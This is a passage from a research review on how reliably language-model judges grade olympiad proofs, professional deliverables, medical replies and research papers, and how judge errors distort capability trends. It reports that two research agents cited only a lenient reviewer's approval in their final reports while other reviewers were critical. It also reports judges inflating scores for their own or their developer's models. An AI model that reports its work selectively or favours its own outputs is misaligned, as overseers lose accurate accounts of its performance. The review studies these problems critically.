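These judges did much better on easier material. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 out of 100, on a measure that combines p and q, on ProcessBench, an older test in which the judge must find the first mistake in a solution. It scored 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify. A research team that validated this judge on ProcessBench and then used it on olympiad solutions would not have known how poorly it performs on them.

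The rule for combining verdicts also affects the results. Under competition rules, a solution is correct only if every step is. Applying this standard lowered GPT-5's p to 86% and raised its q to 94%, because one flagged step meant rejecting the whole solution. GPT-4.1 flagged so few steps that it still accepted 80% of the flawed solutions.

Generator strength mattered here too, but it did not by itself predict which of the three generators' errors were hardest to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged all three sets of solutions, and all caught the most mistakes in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. However, the two stronger judges missed the most mistakes in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 had produced more solutions that were fully correct.

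In one result, a judge does appear to give a stronger model too little credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of the correct steps in GPT-5's, which were better overall. This could be because Gemini couldn't follow the better work or because it preferred its own style, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

For each solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that a model got right when writing it with the share that it judged accurately afterwards. The second share was usually higher, which they find somewhat reassuring. But this is a weak test, because a judge could match the first share by marking every step correct.

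Judges did better with more reasoning. The combined measure for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. Keeping a judge fixed therefore means fixing its reasoning setting as well as its version.

### When the better model is wrong

The same leniency towards strong models has a different effect in pairwise judging. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave eight open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B, pairs of answers to mathematics problems and asked them to judge whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The problems came from three datasets and ranged from grade-school sums to competition questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

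When both answers were correct, the four best judges marked them both correct more than 95% of the time. They were least accurate when both were wrong, which fits the pattern of high p and low q in the other studies.

On questions where exactly one model was right, the judges' accuracy sometimes came close to 100% if that was the generally stronger model, but was often below 20% if it was the weaker one. The judges did not know which model had written which answer, so something in the text must have given the stronger model an advantage. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincing explanations, even when their answers are wrong.

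This bias is harmless or even helpful for ranking models. All the large judges preferred the better model in every pair they compared, and judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters did so in more than 90% of pairs. But the bias seriously distorts measurements of the distance between models. Suppose a newer and an older model are compared on 40 questions that only one of them got right, and the newer model was right on 30. Its true win rate is 75%. If the judge is 95% accurate when the newer model is right and 20% accurate when the older one is, and every mistake goes to the other model, the newer model wins 36.5 comparisons on average, or 91%, which raises the Elo gap from 191 points to 407.

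Random reversals shrink Elo gaps, as shown earlier, but reversals in favour of the stronger model widen them. This is the clearest way in these experiments that a judge could overstate progress from one generation to the next, but the example is close to an extreme. Some of the judges' mistakes were verdicts that both answers were correct, which would count as ties, and the bias was smaller when the two models were closer in ability, as successive versions of a model may often be.

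### Judges that cannot solve the problem

If judges fail because they cannot solve the problem, a judge's own score on a test should predict how well it marks that test. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average across their 15 judges, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the ability to solve the problems. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy (the average of p and q) levelled off at about 65%, so better solvers were only slightly better judges.

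Zhou and colleagues also cite *No Free Labels* (2025), in which Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, also found that judges score higher on questions they can answer themselves, but then showed that much of this difference was misleading. They had 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2, mark answers from three smaller models. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it could answer itself and 33 on those it could not.

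However, the generator also tends to get wrong the questions that a judge cannot answer. Judges lean towards accepting answers, so they judge correct answers more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they can answer the question themselves. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the generator was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it accurately was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5.

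The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues compared different judges and found that better solvers were better judges overall. Lin and colleagues compared questions for the same judge and found that knowing the answer to a question helped only modestly. Choosing a stronger judge is therefore a reasonable way to reduce errors, but keeping only the questions that the judge can solve will still leave some wrong verdicts.

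Lin and colleagues also measured level errors directly, as the share of answers that the judge called correct minus the share that were. On MMLU-Pro, every judge overstated the share of correct answers, by 11 points (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the excess was only 1 to 7 points. The formula predicts this drop on easier material, which is one way that inflation flattens a trend.

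As a remedy, Lin and colleagues had each judge answer the question first, then gave it that answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved judging once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn that the judge may reject correct answers that differ from its own. The method may therefore judge today's generators more accurately but miss the progress of later ones that overtake the judge.

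### Judges from 2026

Most of these judges are old for this field, but two studies from 2026 tested newer ones. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers tool use, in which a model completes a task by calling software functions. One call often needs the result of another. For example, the model might have to look up a customer's number before it can list the customer's orders. A program scored whether the model had chosen the right tools, filled in their inputs correctly, called them in a valid order and covered the whole request. Six judges scored the same work, and the researchers compared their scores with the program's.

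Four open models and GPT-5.4 generated the answers. The judges' agreement with the program fell steadily as tasks got harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they had no reference answer. On hard tasks without a reference, all six judges agreed with the program between 77% and 82% of the time, although they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to the largest commercial systems. This resembles the levelling-off that Zhou and colleagues saw on hard mathematics problems.

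The limit can shift somewhat. Detailed rubrics raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and generator. Asking judges to reason step by step made almost no difference. According to *AgentJudgeBench*, providing a reference lowered agreement for some judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because they followed it too closely.

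These figures are agreement rates, so they don't show whether the judges would understate or overstate a trend. The program is also an imperfect standard. Among judges given a reference, QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most closely with human graders.

The second study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), is much more favourable to the newest judges. It tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, the set of difficult answer pairs by Tan and colleagues. The JudgeBench test used 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the labels 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them 92% of the time. GPT-4o matched 67% and Llama 3.3 70B matched 66%, while guessing would give about 50%.

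Recently released models were not always good judges. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, both came out in March 2026, but GPT-5.4 reached 81% and GPT-5.4-mini only 70%. Agreement with human preferences did not show which judges were better either. All 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, where Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth, though it ranked twentieth on JudgeBench.

The best judges of 2026 are clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judges in the earlier experiments, so a q of 17% would be wrong for them. But JudgeBench first appeared in 2024, so Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were judging the work of much older models. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes are easiest to catch in such cases. A high score on JudgeBench is therefore weak evidence of how the same judges would treat wrong answers from models as strong as themselves.

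The closest evidence on that point is still Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the wrong steps in solutions that it and two other leading models of 2025 had written. Qwen2.5-72B did far worse, missing 85%, but even GPT-5's error rates, if they stayed constant, would reduce a true gain of 20 points to a measured gain of about 15. The older judges' error rates still matter for older curves, because a benchmark with a frozen judge from 2024 still has that judge's p and q.

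## Comparisons with expert graders of mathematical proofs

Experts who grade whole proofs apply a stricter standard than an answer key does, and they mostly agree on which proofs are correct. Because language models have quickly become better at writing proofs, researchers have been able to collect grades from both experts and language-model judges on the same proofs, written by models of very different strength.

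### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, one of the hardest contests for American high-school students. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter any training data, and added five more later. Each model tried each problem four times. A proof could earn up to seven points, with partial credit for real progress, so the maximum score for all six problems was 42.

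The four graders had either competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for their national team. Two of them independently marked each proof, using a scheme the researchers drew up from checked solutions. The graders did not know which model had written a proof, although the five later models were not fully anonymous.

The proofs received very low scores. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or fewer. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

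Petrov and colleagues then had o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 mark the same proofs. Each judge had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof. The experts gave the 11 models 4.6 points on average, while o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. In the most extreme case, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, 22 times the experts' 0.9.

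The third judge, o4-mini, came much closer to the experts' marks, mainly because it caught more of the mistakes that invalidate a proof. But it gave OpenAI's models, including itself, 41% more points than other models after adjusting for the experts' marks. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points and o3-mini 11.1, while the experts gave each about 1. Its mark for Claude 3.7 was 2.0, close to the experts' 1.5.

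### Why the factor was so large

The ratio of a judge's score to the experts' score can easily be large when the experts' score is close to zero. o3-mini gave its own proofs 18.6 points too many, which multiplied their score by 22. It gave o4-mini's proofs 13.3 points too many, but the experts had given those proofs 8.0 points, so the ratio was less than 3. The maximum score was 42 points, so no judge could inflate a score by a factor of 22 if the experts' score was above 2.

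The number of extra points matters more for a trend than the factor does, because a high starting score leaves less room to rise. Suppose a later model writes perfect proofs and o3-mini gives them the full 42 points. The true gain over o3-mini's own proofs is 41.1 points, but the measured gain is 22.5, or 55% of the true gain. This example favors the judge, since it assumes the judge grades the better model correctly.

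The actual marks are compressed even more. The experts gave the four best models 10.0 points on average and the other seven 1.5, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap was 6.7 points when o4-mini graded the proofs, 3.7 when Claude 3.7 did and 1.9 when o3-mini did.

Some of the 11 models are older and newer products of the same company, so the marks also provide a small test of how judges score successive generations. The table shows how many points out of 42 the newer model gained over the older one in three such pairs, calculated from the average scores.

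| Older and newer model | Experts | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and its May 2025 version | 10.6 | 5.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| o1-pro and o3 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini and o4-mini | 7.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

All nine measured gains are smaller than the experts' figure. The experts' score for DeepSeek-R1 rose sixfold from the old version to the new one, but o3-mini gave the new version a slightly lower score.

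The sample has only 24 proofs per model, and most of the newer models' points came from the two easiest problems. The experts marked the newer models' proofs in the later round, when they might have known which model wrote each proof. But they would have had to mark very generously to create gains this large, and the judges' marks for the older models are implausible whatever the experts knew about the newer ones.

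The inflation also varied between models of similar ability. o3-mini gave its highest mark, 23.8, to QwQ, which got 1.2 from the experts. It gave Flash-Thinking 10.5, compared with the experts' 1.8. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for judges to interpret, and that Flash-Thinking confused them by often presenting several attempts together. If so, a developer could produce a false gain of several points just by improving how a model presents its solutions.

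### Right-or-wrong verdicts on 5,000 proofs

Judges do much better when they only have to say whether a proof is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts label 5,062 proofs by six models. The proofs covered 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, and the researchers aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time. About a tenth of the proofs received labels from two experts, who agreed on 90.4% of them. This implies that each expert errs on about 5% of proofs if their errors are independent.

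Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the experts' labels 89.3% of the time with a single verdict and 90.8% with a majority vote of five. The researchers call this human-level judging, based on a human figure of 90.4%. That figure comes from all the proofs that two experts marked rather than from the 292 test proofs, but the researchers don't expect this to affect the comparison much because both sets come from the same corpus.

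Expert errors make GPT-5 look less accurate than it is. If experts err 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would match a single expert's label only 95% of the time. An agreement rate of 89.3% then implies that GPT-5 was wrong on about 6% of proofs, again assuming independent errors. If p and q stay constant, the formula gives a slope between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on how GPT-5's errors divide between correct and wrong proofs. GPT-5 would then measure a true gain of 20 points as 16 to 18 points.

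Most of the other judges were worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 85.4% of the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 70.6% and GPT-4.1 matched 61.4%. A judge that rejected every proof would have matched 64%.

o4-mini served as a judge in both studies. It matched 83.8% of the labels in the corpus, but gave twice as many points as the experts on the USA Olympiad. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's few problems, older judges and harder task of assigning points, and to their own more careful instructions. The share of correct proofs probably matters too, because when almost every proof fails, as in the Olympiad study, nearly all of a judge's errors can only raise the score.

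Dekoninck and colleagues also compared how accurately four models judged their own proofs and one another's. All but Qwen3-235B were least accurate on their own. o3, for example, matched 77% of the labels on its own proofs and 85% to 88% on those by the other three models. The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognizing their own mistakes, although accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too harsh. If the judge is also one of the models plotted on a capability curve, its own point is likely to be the least reliable.

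The labels have one weakness as an independent standard. Partway through the project, the experts began to see o4-mini's summaries of possible problems in each proof. The researchers found no significant difference in the experts' agreement with o4-mini before and after this change.

### Partial credit

Judges have more difficulty assessing how far an incomplete proof got. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7, first without a reference. The proofs came in two sets, one with proofs by 12 models for the 2025 USA Olympiad and IMO, and the other with 90 of Gemini's own proofs for problems from earlier IMO shortlists.

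Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it almost never gave a mark below 3, even for proofs with no useful progress. A model that proved nothing would therefore get at least 3 out of 7, or 43%, on most problems. A mark of 3 on every problem adds up to 18 points on a 42-point paper, close to the 19.5 that o3-mini gave itself.

A minimum mark like this affects the shape of a curve as well as its slope. In the simplest case, a judge gives 3 points to every proof that deserves 3 or fewer and marks all others correctly. Generators could then improve from worthless proofs to nearly half-finished ones without raising the measured score. The score would start to climb only once they passed 3 points, so steady progress would look like a sudden breakthrough.

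Mahdavi and colleagues reduced Gemini's grading errors by giving it a rubric based on known solutions. Their system sorts these solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof. It then makes the rubric by breaking a solution into its main steps and dividing the seven points among them. On the first set, Gemini's marks were originally off by 2.3 points on average. Adding a similar solution without a rubric made almost no difference, but the best version of the full system reduced the error to 1.3 points.

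Averaging repeated marks from the original judge did not consistently help, which suggests that most of its error was systematic. To balance the set, the researchers kept only about one in seven of the proofs that scored zero. A judge that never gives a mark below 3 would therefore look worse on the full collection.

### Judges from 2026, with and without a marking scheme

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer judges on 48 attempted solutions to the 2025 USA Olympiad. They made the attempts by planting mistakes in correct solutions, rather than collecting attempts from models. The mistakes, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, were meant to lose a chosen number of points. Two experts then marked each attempt out of 7.

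The study's main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. In the full setting, where judges had a reference solution and marking scheme, every judge scored below 0.70. In the blind setting, where they had neither, the best judge scored 0.53.

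The direction of the errors also depended on the setting. The table shows how far a single verdict from each judge was above or below the experts' score on average, in points out of 7.

| Judge | Full setting | Blind setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | −0.6 | −1.4 |

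The study tested some models both with and without reasoning. Counting each version as a separate judge, 18 of 20 judges were too generous in the full setting, and 11 of 14 were too harsh in the blind setting.

A marking scheme seems to make judges more generous. Ospanov and colleagues found that the weaker judges tended to award most of the points on each line of the scheme, even when a proof only partly satisfied that line. Without a scheme, some small judges, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts.

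Without a marking scheme, a judge has to work out its own solution and mark the attempt against it, much like the judges that mark by their own answers. The harsh marks in the blind setting are some of the clearest evidence that judges can give too little credit. But most of these proofs contained a planted mistake, so the judges were undervaluing partly correct work rather than work better than their own.

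A benchmark that changes its marking procedure between editions can show a false trend. GPT-5's average mark is 1.0 point too high with a marking scheme and 0.6 too low without one, so adding a scheme would raise scores by about 1.6 points out of 7, or 22% of the scale, with no improvement in the generators. A better procedure could instead lower scores. Ospanov and colleagues designed one in which the model argues for each possible mark and then repeatedly assesses how fair those arguments are. It reduced the excess in Gemini 3 Pro's marks from 1.4 points to 0.3, so introducing it partway through a series would look like a decline in capability.

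These judges include models released as late as April 2026, but the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, which they had used to generate additional test data. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to catch than the ones generators make on their own.

### Why a high correlation can hide a wrong slope

The most favourable result for judges in this area comes from Google DeepMind. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

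These figures show that the grader can distinguish strong systems from weak ones, but not whether it measures the gaps between them correctly. Correlation measures how closely the points on a chart follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope. In the first example of three generations, where true scores of 40%, 60% and 80% came out as 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1 even though the measured gains are half the true ones. Any judge with the same p and q for every generator gives a correlation of 1, provided p + q is more than 1.

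The slope of the best-fitting line depends on the correlation and on how widely the two sets of scores spread:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of measured scores ÷ standard deviation of true scores)

With a correlation of 0.87, the slope is 0.87 if the judge's scores are spread as widely as the experts', 0.44 if they are spread half as widely, and 1.3 if they are spread one and a half times as widely. A judge with this correlation could therefore understate gains by more than half or overstate them by almost a third.

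This happens with real judges. In the *RefGrader* experiment, Gemini's marks without a reference had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' on the first set, but they were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average mark would have come closer to the experts, with a typical error of 1.9 points. On proofs that Ospanov and colleagues generated with a model, GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended marks, but they were 3.4 points too high on average and the weighted kappa was only 0.12.

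A high correlation is also easier to reach when the models vary widely in ability. The experts' scores on the advanced problems ranged from 2.9% for Claude Opus 4 to 65.7% for DeepMind's own IMO system. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, released about four months apart, scored 20.5% and 20.0%. A grader could score either of those two several points above the other and still correlate very highly with the experts across the whole set.

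Averaging over many problems also improves agreement with experts. In another test, Luong and colleagues had models sort 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect, without a reference. The best judge, o3, chose the experts' category 54% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers attribute the gap between these results and the high correlations partly to the missing references and partly to averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out errors in individual marks. Averaging would not remove systematic errors, such as leniency towards weak proofs.

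Judges can also be better at comparing proofs than at marking them. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose the best of its own eight attempts at each problem. Marking the attempts separately raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, while comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%. Comparison therefore helps in picking a good proof, but a ranking doesn't show how many proofs are correct.

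DeepMind's grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalized correct proofs for taking an unconventional approach. These penalties fit the claim that judges understate progress by marking down approaches that are new to them. Luong and colleagues report that they were occasional, whereas *RefGrader* and the USA Olympiad study found that the usual error was giving weak proofs too much credit. In these studies of proofs, judges understate progress mainly by overrating the older, weaker models.

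## Comparisons with experts on professional, research and creative work

Experts usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct, but they often disagree about the quality of a business report or a story, and no answer key can settle who is right. Researchers who test judges on such work therefore check whether a judge agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert would. Several judges now come close to that standard, but a judge that meets it can still distort a trend.

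### Professional deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are based on real work in 44 occupations. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task, and the result may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared each model's deliverable with a professional's. The deliverables were unlabeled, although some models had a recognizable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, and OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time.

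Experts made the comparisons behind that trend, so a language-model judge's errors cannot have distorted it. But evaluating each model took 1,980 comparisons, averaging over an hour each. As a less time-consuming alternative, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader, built on GPT-5, to make the comparisons.

The automated grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves. Agreement was defined as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, with a win for the model scored as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore get at least 50%, so both figures reflect weaker agreement than they seem to.

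As on MT-Bench, agreement was highest for the most lopsided comparisons, which here were between the weakest models and a professional. Validating a grader on older models will therefore overstate its reliability on the newest ones.

The grader also agreed less often with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, since the grader is an OpenAI model. If they are right, it overrates those models and would make OpenAI's progress look too fast. The agreement rate can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether the grader's errors favor those models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

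Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which language-model judges compare deliverables from different models. The first edition used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, and GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 Elo points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866.

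The difference of 438 points can't be read as progress, because the scores come from different editions of GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges instead of a single one, and a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, at 1,600 points. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* dates the switch to a panel to June 2026. Measuring a trend with GDPval-AA requires either using scores from one edition or having the new panel compare the old models' work again.

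Judges seem to match experts more closely when they only have to check stated criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts and several judges marked which criteria GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met on 101 tasks. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (the unweighted form of the measure used for the olympiad proofs), was 0.59 between the two experts, 0.60 between the experts and either GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, and 0.54 between the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5.

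On German legal problems, the judge's average mark in *BenGER* (2026) was within 0.01 points of the blind human reviewers' average. This rules out a large overall bias towards high or low marks, but the judge could still misstate a trend. If it overrated weak solutions and underrated strong ones by the same amount, the errors would cancel out in the average.

The judge's marks also correlated less with human marks when a model had written the solution. For the correctness of the result, the correlation was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on model-written ones. Part of that drop could be because the models' solutions varied less in quality. But a capability curve consists entirely of model-written work, so a high correlation on human-written solutions is weak evidence that the curve is right.

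### Medical answers

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, which has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a model's reply meets them. For example, a reply might gain points for sending someone with chest pain to hospital and lose points for suggesting a dangerous dose.

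HealthBench's developers checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' verdicts on the same replies. Its macro-F1 was 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, who also report that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". Each is calculated as follows:

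F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

*ClinConsensus* (2026) points out that macro-F1 gives both verdicts equal weight, however rare one of them is. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1's score is well short of 1, partly because the physicians disagreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, and in 13% both when nothing was uncertain and when medicine has no settled answer.

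As with the proof labels, experts' own errors make a judge look less accurate than it is, and here the effect is much larger. Suppose we treat one physician's verdicts as the truth and a second physician as the judge. Each marks 77% of criteria as met, and they disagree on about 22%. The second physician accepts 86% of the criteria the first accepts (p) and rejects 52% of those the first rejects (q). The slope is therefore 0.38, so a true gain of 20 points would be measured as less than 8.

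Physicians are presumably better graders than this calculation implies, because it attributes both physicians' mistakes to the second one. Error rates based on a single expert's labels therefore exaggerate how much a judge understates a trend, unless the judge and the expert tend to make the same mistakes.

Several experts give a fairer standard than one. In the design of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently mark 159 replies. The researchers compare each physician with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. The automated grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its margin of error includes the physicians' average. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all 159 replies, so even a perfect result could not show whether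 the grader treats successive models alike.

The same problem affects HealthBench over time. Artificial Analysis still used GPT-4.1 to grade it in late 2026, but the physicians' verdicts date from 2025 at the latest, so they can't cover replies from 2026 models. Macro-F1 also treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected criteria symmetrically, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 grades the best replies too generously or too harshly.

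### Research papers

Few people can assess a research paper as well as someone who has spent months on the same question. For this reason, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents are models that can run code and use other tools on their own. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each paper.

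The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The reviewers criticized arbitrary choices of data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing.

Models also reviewed the papers. During the project, each agent sent drafts to a second agent that saw only the draft and a NeurIPS review form, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents also used three outside reviewing tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink were far more critical. Both agents cited the Stanford tool's lenient verdict in their final reports, and a developer who relied on that tool alone could have made the same mistake.

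The second agent's final reviews identified many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with numerous minor complaints. They say they cannot establish how accurate the model reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The experiment tests q on only two papers and does not test p, so it can't show whether a judge would recognise an excellent paper by a future agent.

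Experts are also inconsistent about which papers are excellent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. If we treat one committee's decisions as correct, the other committee's p is only about 50%.

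### Crowding at the top of the scale

A judge that gives nearly everything high marks can rank work in roughly the right order and still hide most of the differences in quality. In a clear example from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. An examining committee and GPT-4o both marked their work, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

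GPT-4o gave higher marks than the committee throughout. It also failed to distinguish the work of GPT-4 and Claude from the much worse work of Bielik, a Polish model. Its marks were broadly similar to the committee's for style and language but very different for legal substance, where it overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee had listed. In proof grading, judges also gave weak proofs too much credit.

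Judges that give nearly everything high marks can look reliable because they agree with one another. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three judges scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations on six scales from 0 to 5. For consistency of tone, Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was 0.81, the highest of the six scales. But the intraclass correlation, which is high only if the judges also separate better messages from worse ones in the same way, was 0.28, because nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 and so varied little between messages.

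A psychologist also rated 173 of the messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for crisis handling were on average 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's. As with o3-mini's olympiad marks, this leaves little room for later models' scores to rise. If the psychologist rates a response 3 and Gemini rates it 4.89, an improvement to a perfect 5 would raise Gemini's score by at most 0.11.

The psychologist worked for the authors' own lab and had helped to design the test, so other experts need to confirm the figure of 1.89. But the judges clearly differed. Gemini marked 9.7% of the responses to a crisis as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%, so a curve based on Gemini's scores would start much closer to the ceiling.

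Crowding matters even more when researchers turn scores into a pass rate. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' results to predict how long tasks take people, had Gemini 3 Pro score GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. A 4 meant good text with minor mistakes in the files. If a judge gives a 4 to work that deserves a 3, the pass rate can approach 100% while much of the work is still mediocre, and later improvements will hardly raise it. *BRIDGE* acknowledges that its scores are at best a proxy for expert preferences, since the judge had no professional's deliverable for comparison.

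Pairwise judging avoids this ceiling because a judge that rates both answers highly must still choose one or declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues chose win rates for GDPval partly for this reason, and they suggest replacing the professional's work as the baseline with work from increasingly strong models.

### Qualities that people prefer but cannot state

Readers can find a story gripping without being able to say why, and a judge that works from a list of criteria will miss whatever the list leaves out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences such lists can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, journalism, mathematics and academic research, along with 317 million real-world judgments such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances.

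For each of 42 tasks, they built three predictors of which texts people had preferred:

- The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The second added criteria in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. A language-model judge scored each text on these criteria.
- The third was a model trained on the texts and people's preferences, so it could also learn qualities that no criterion described.

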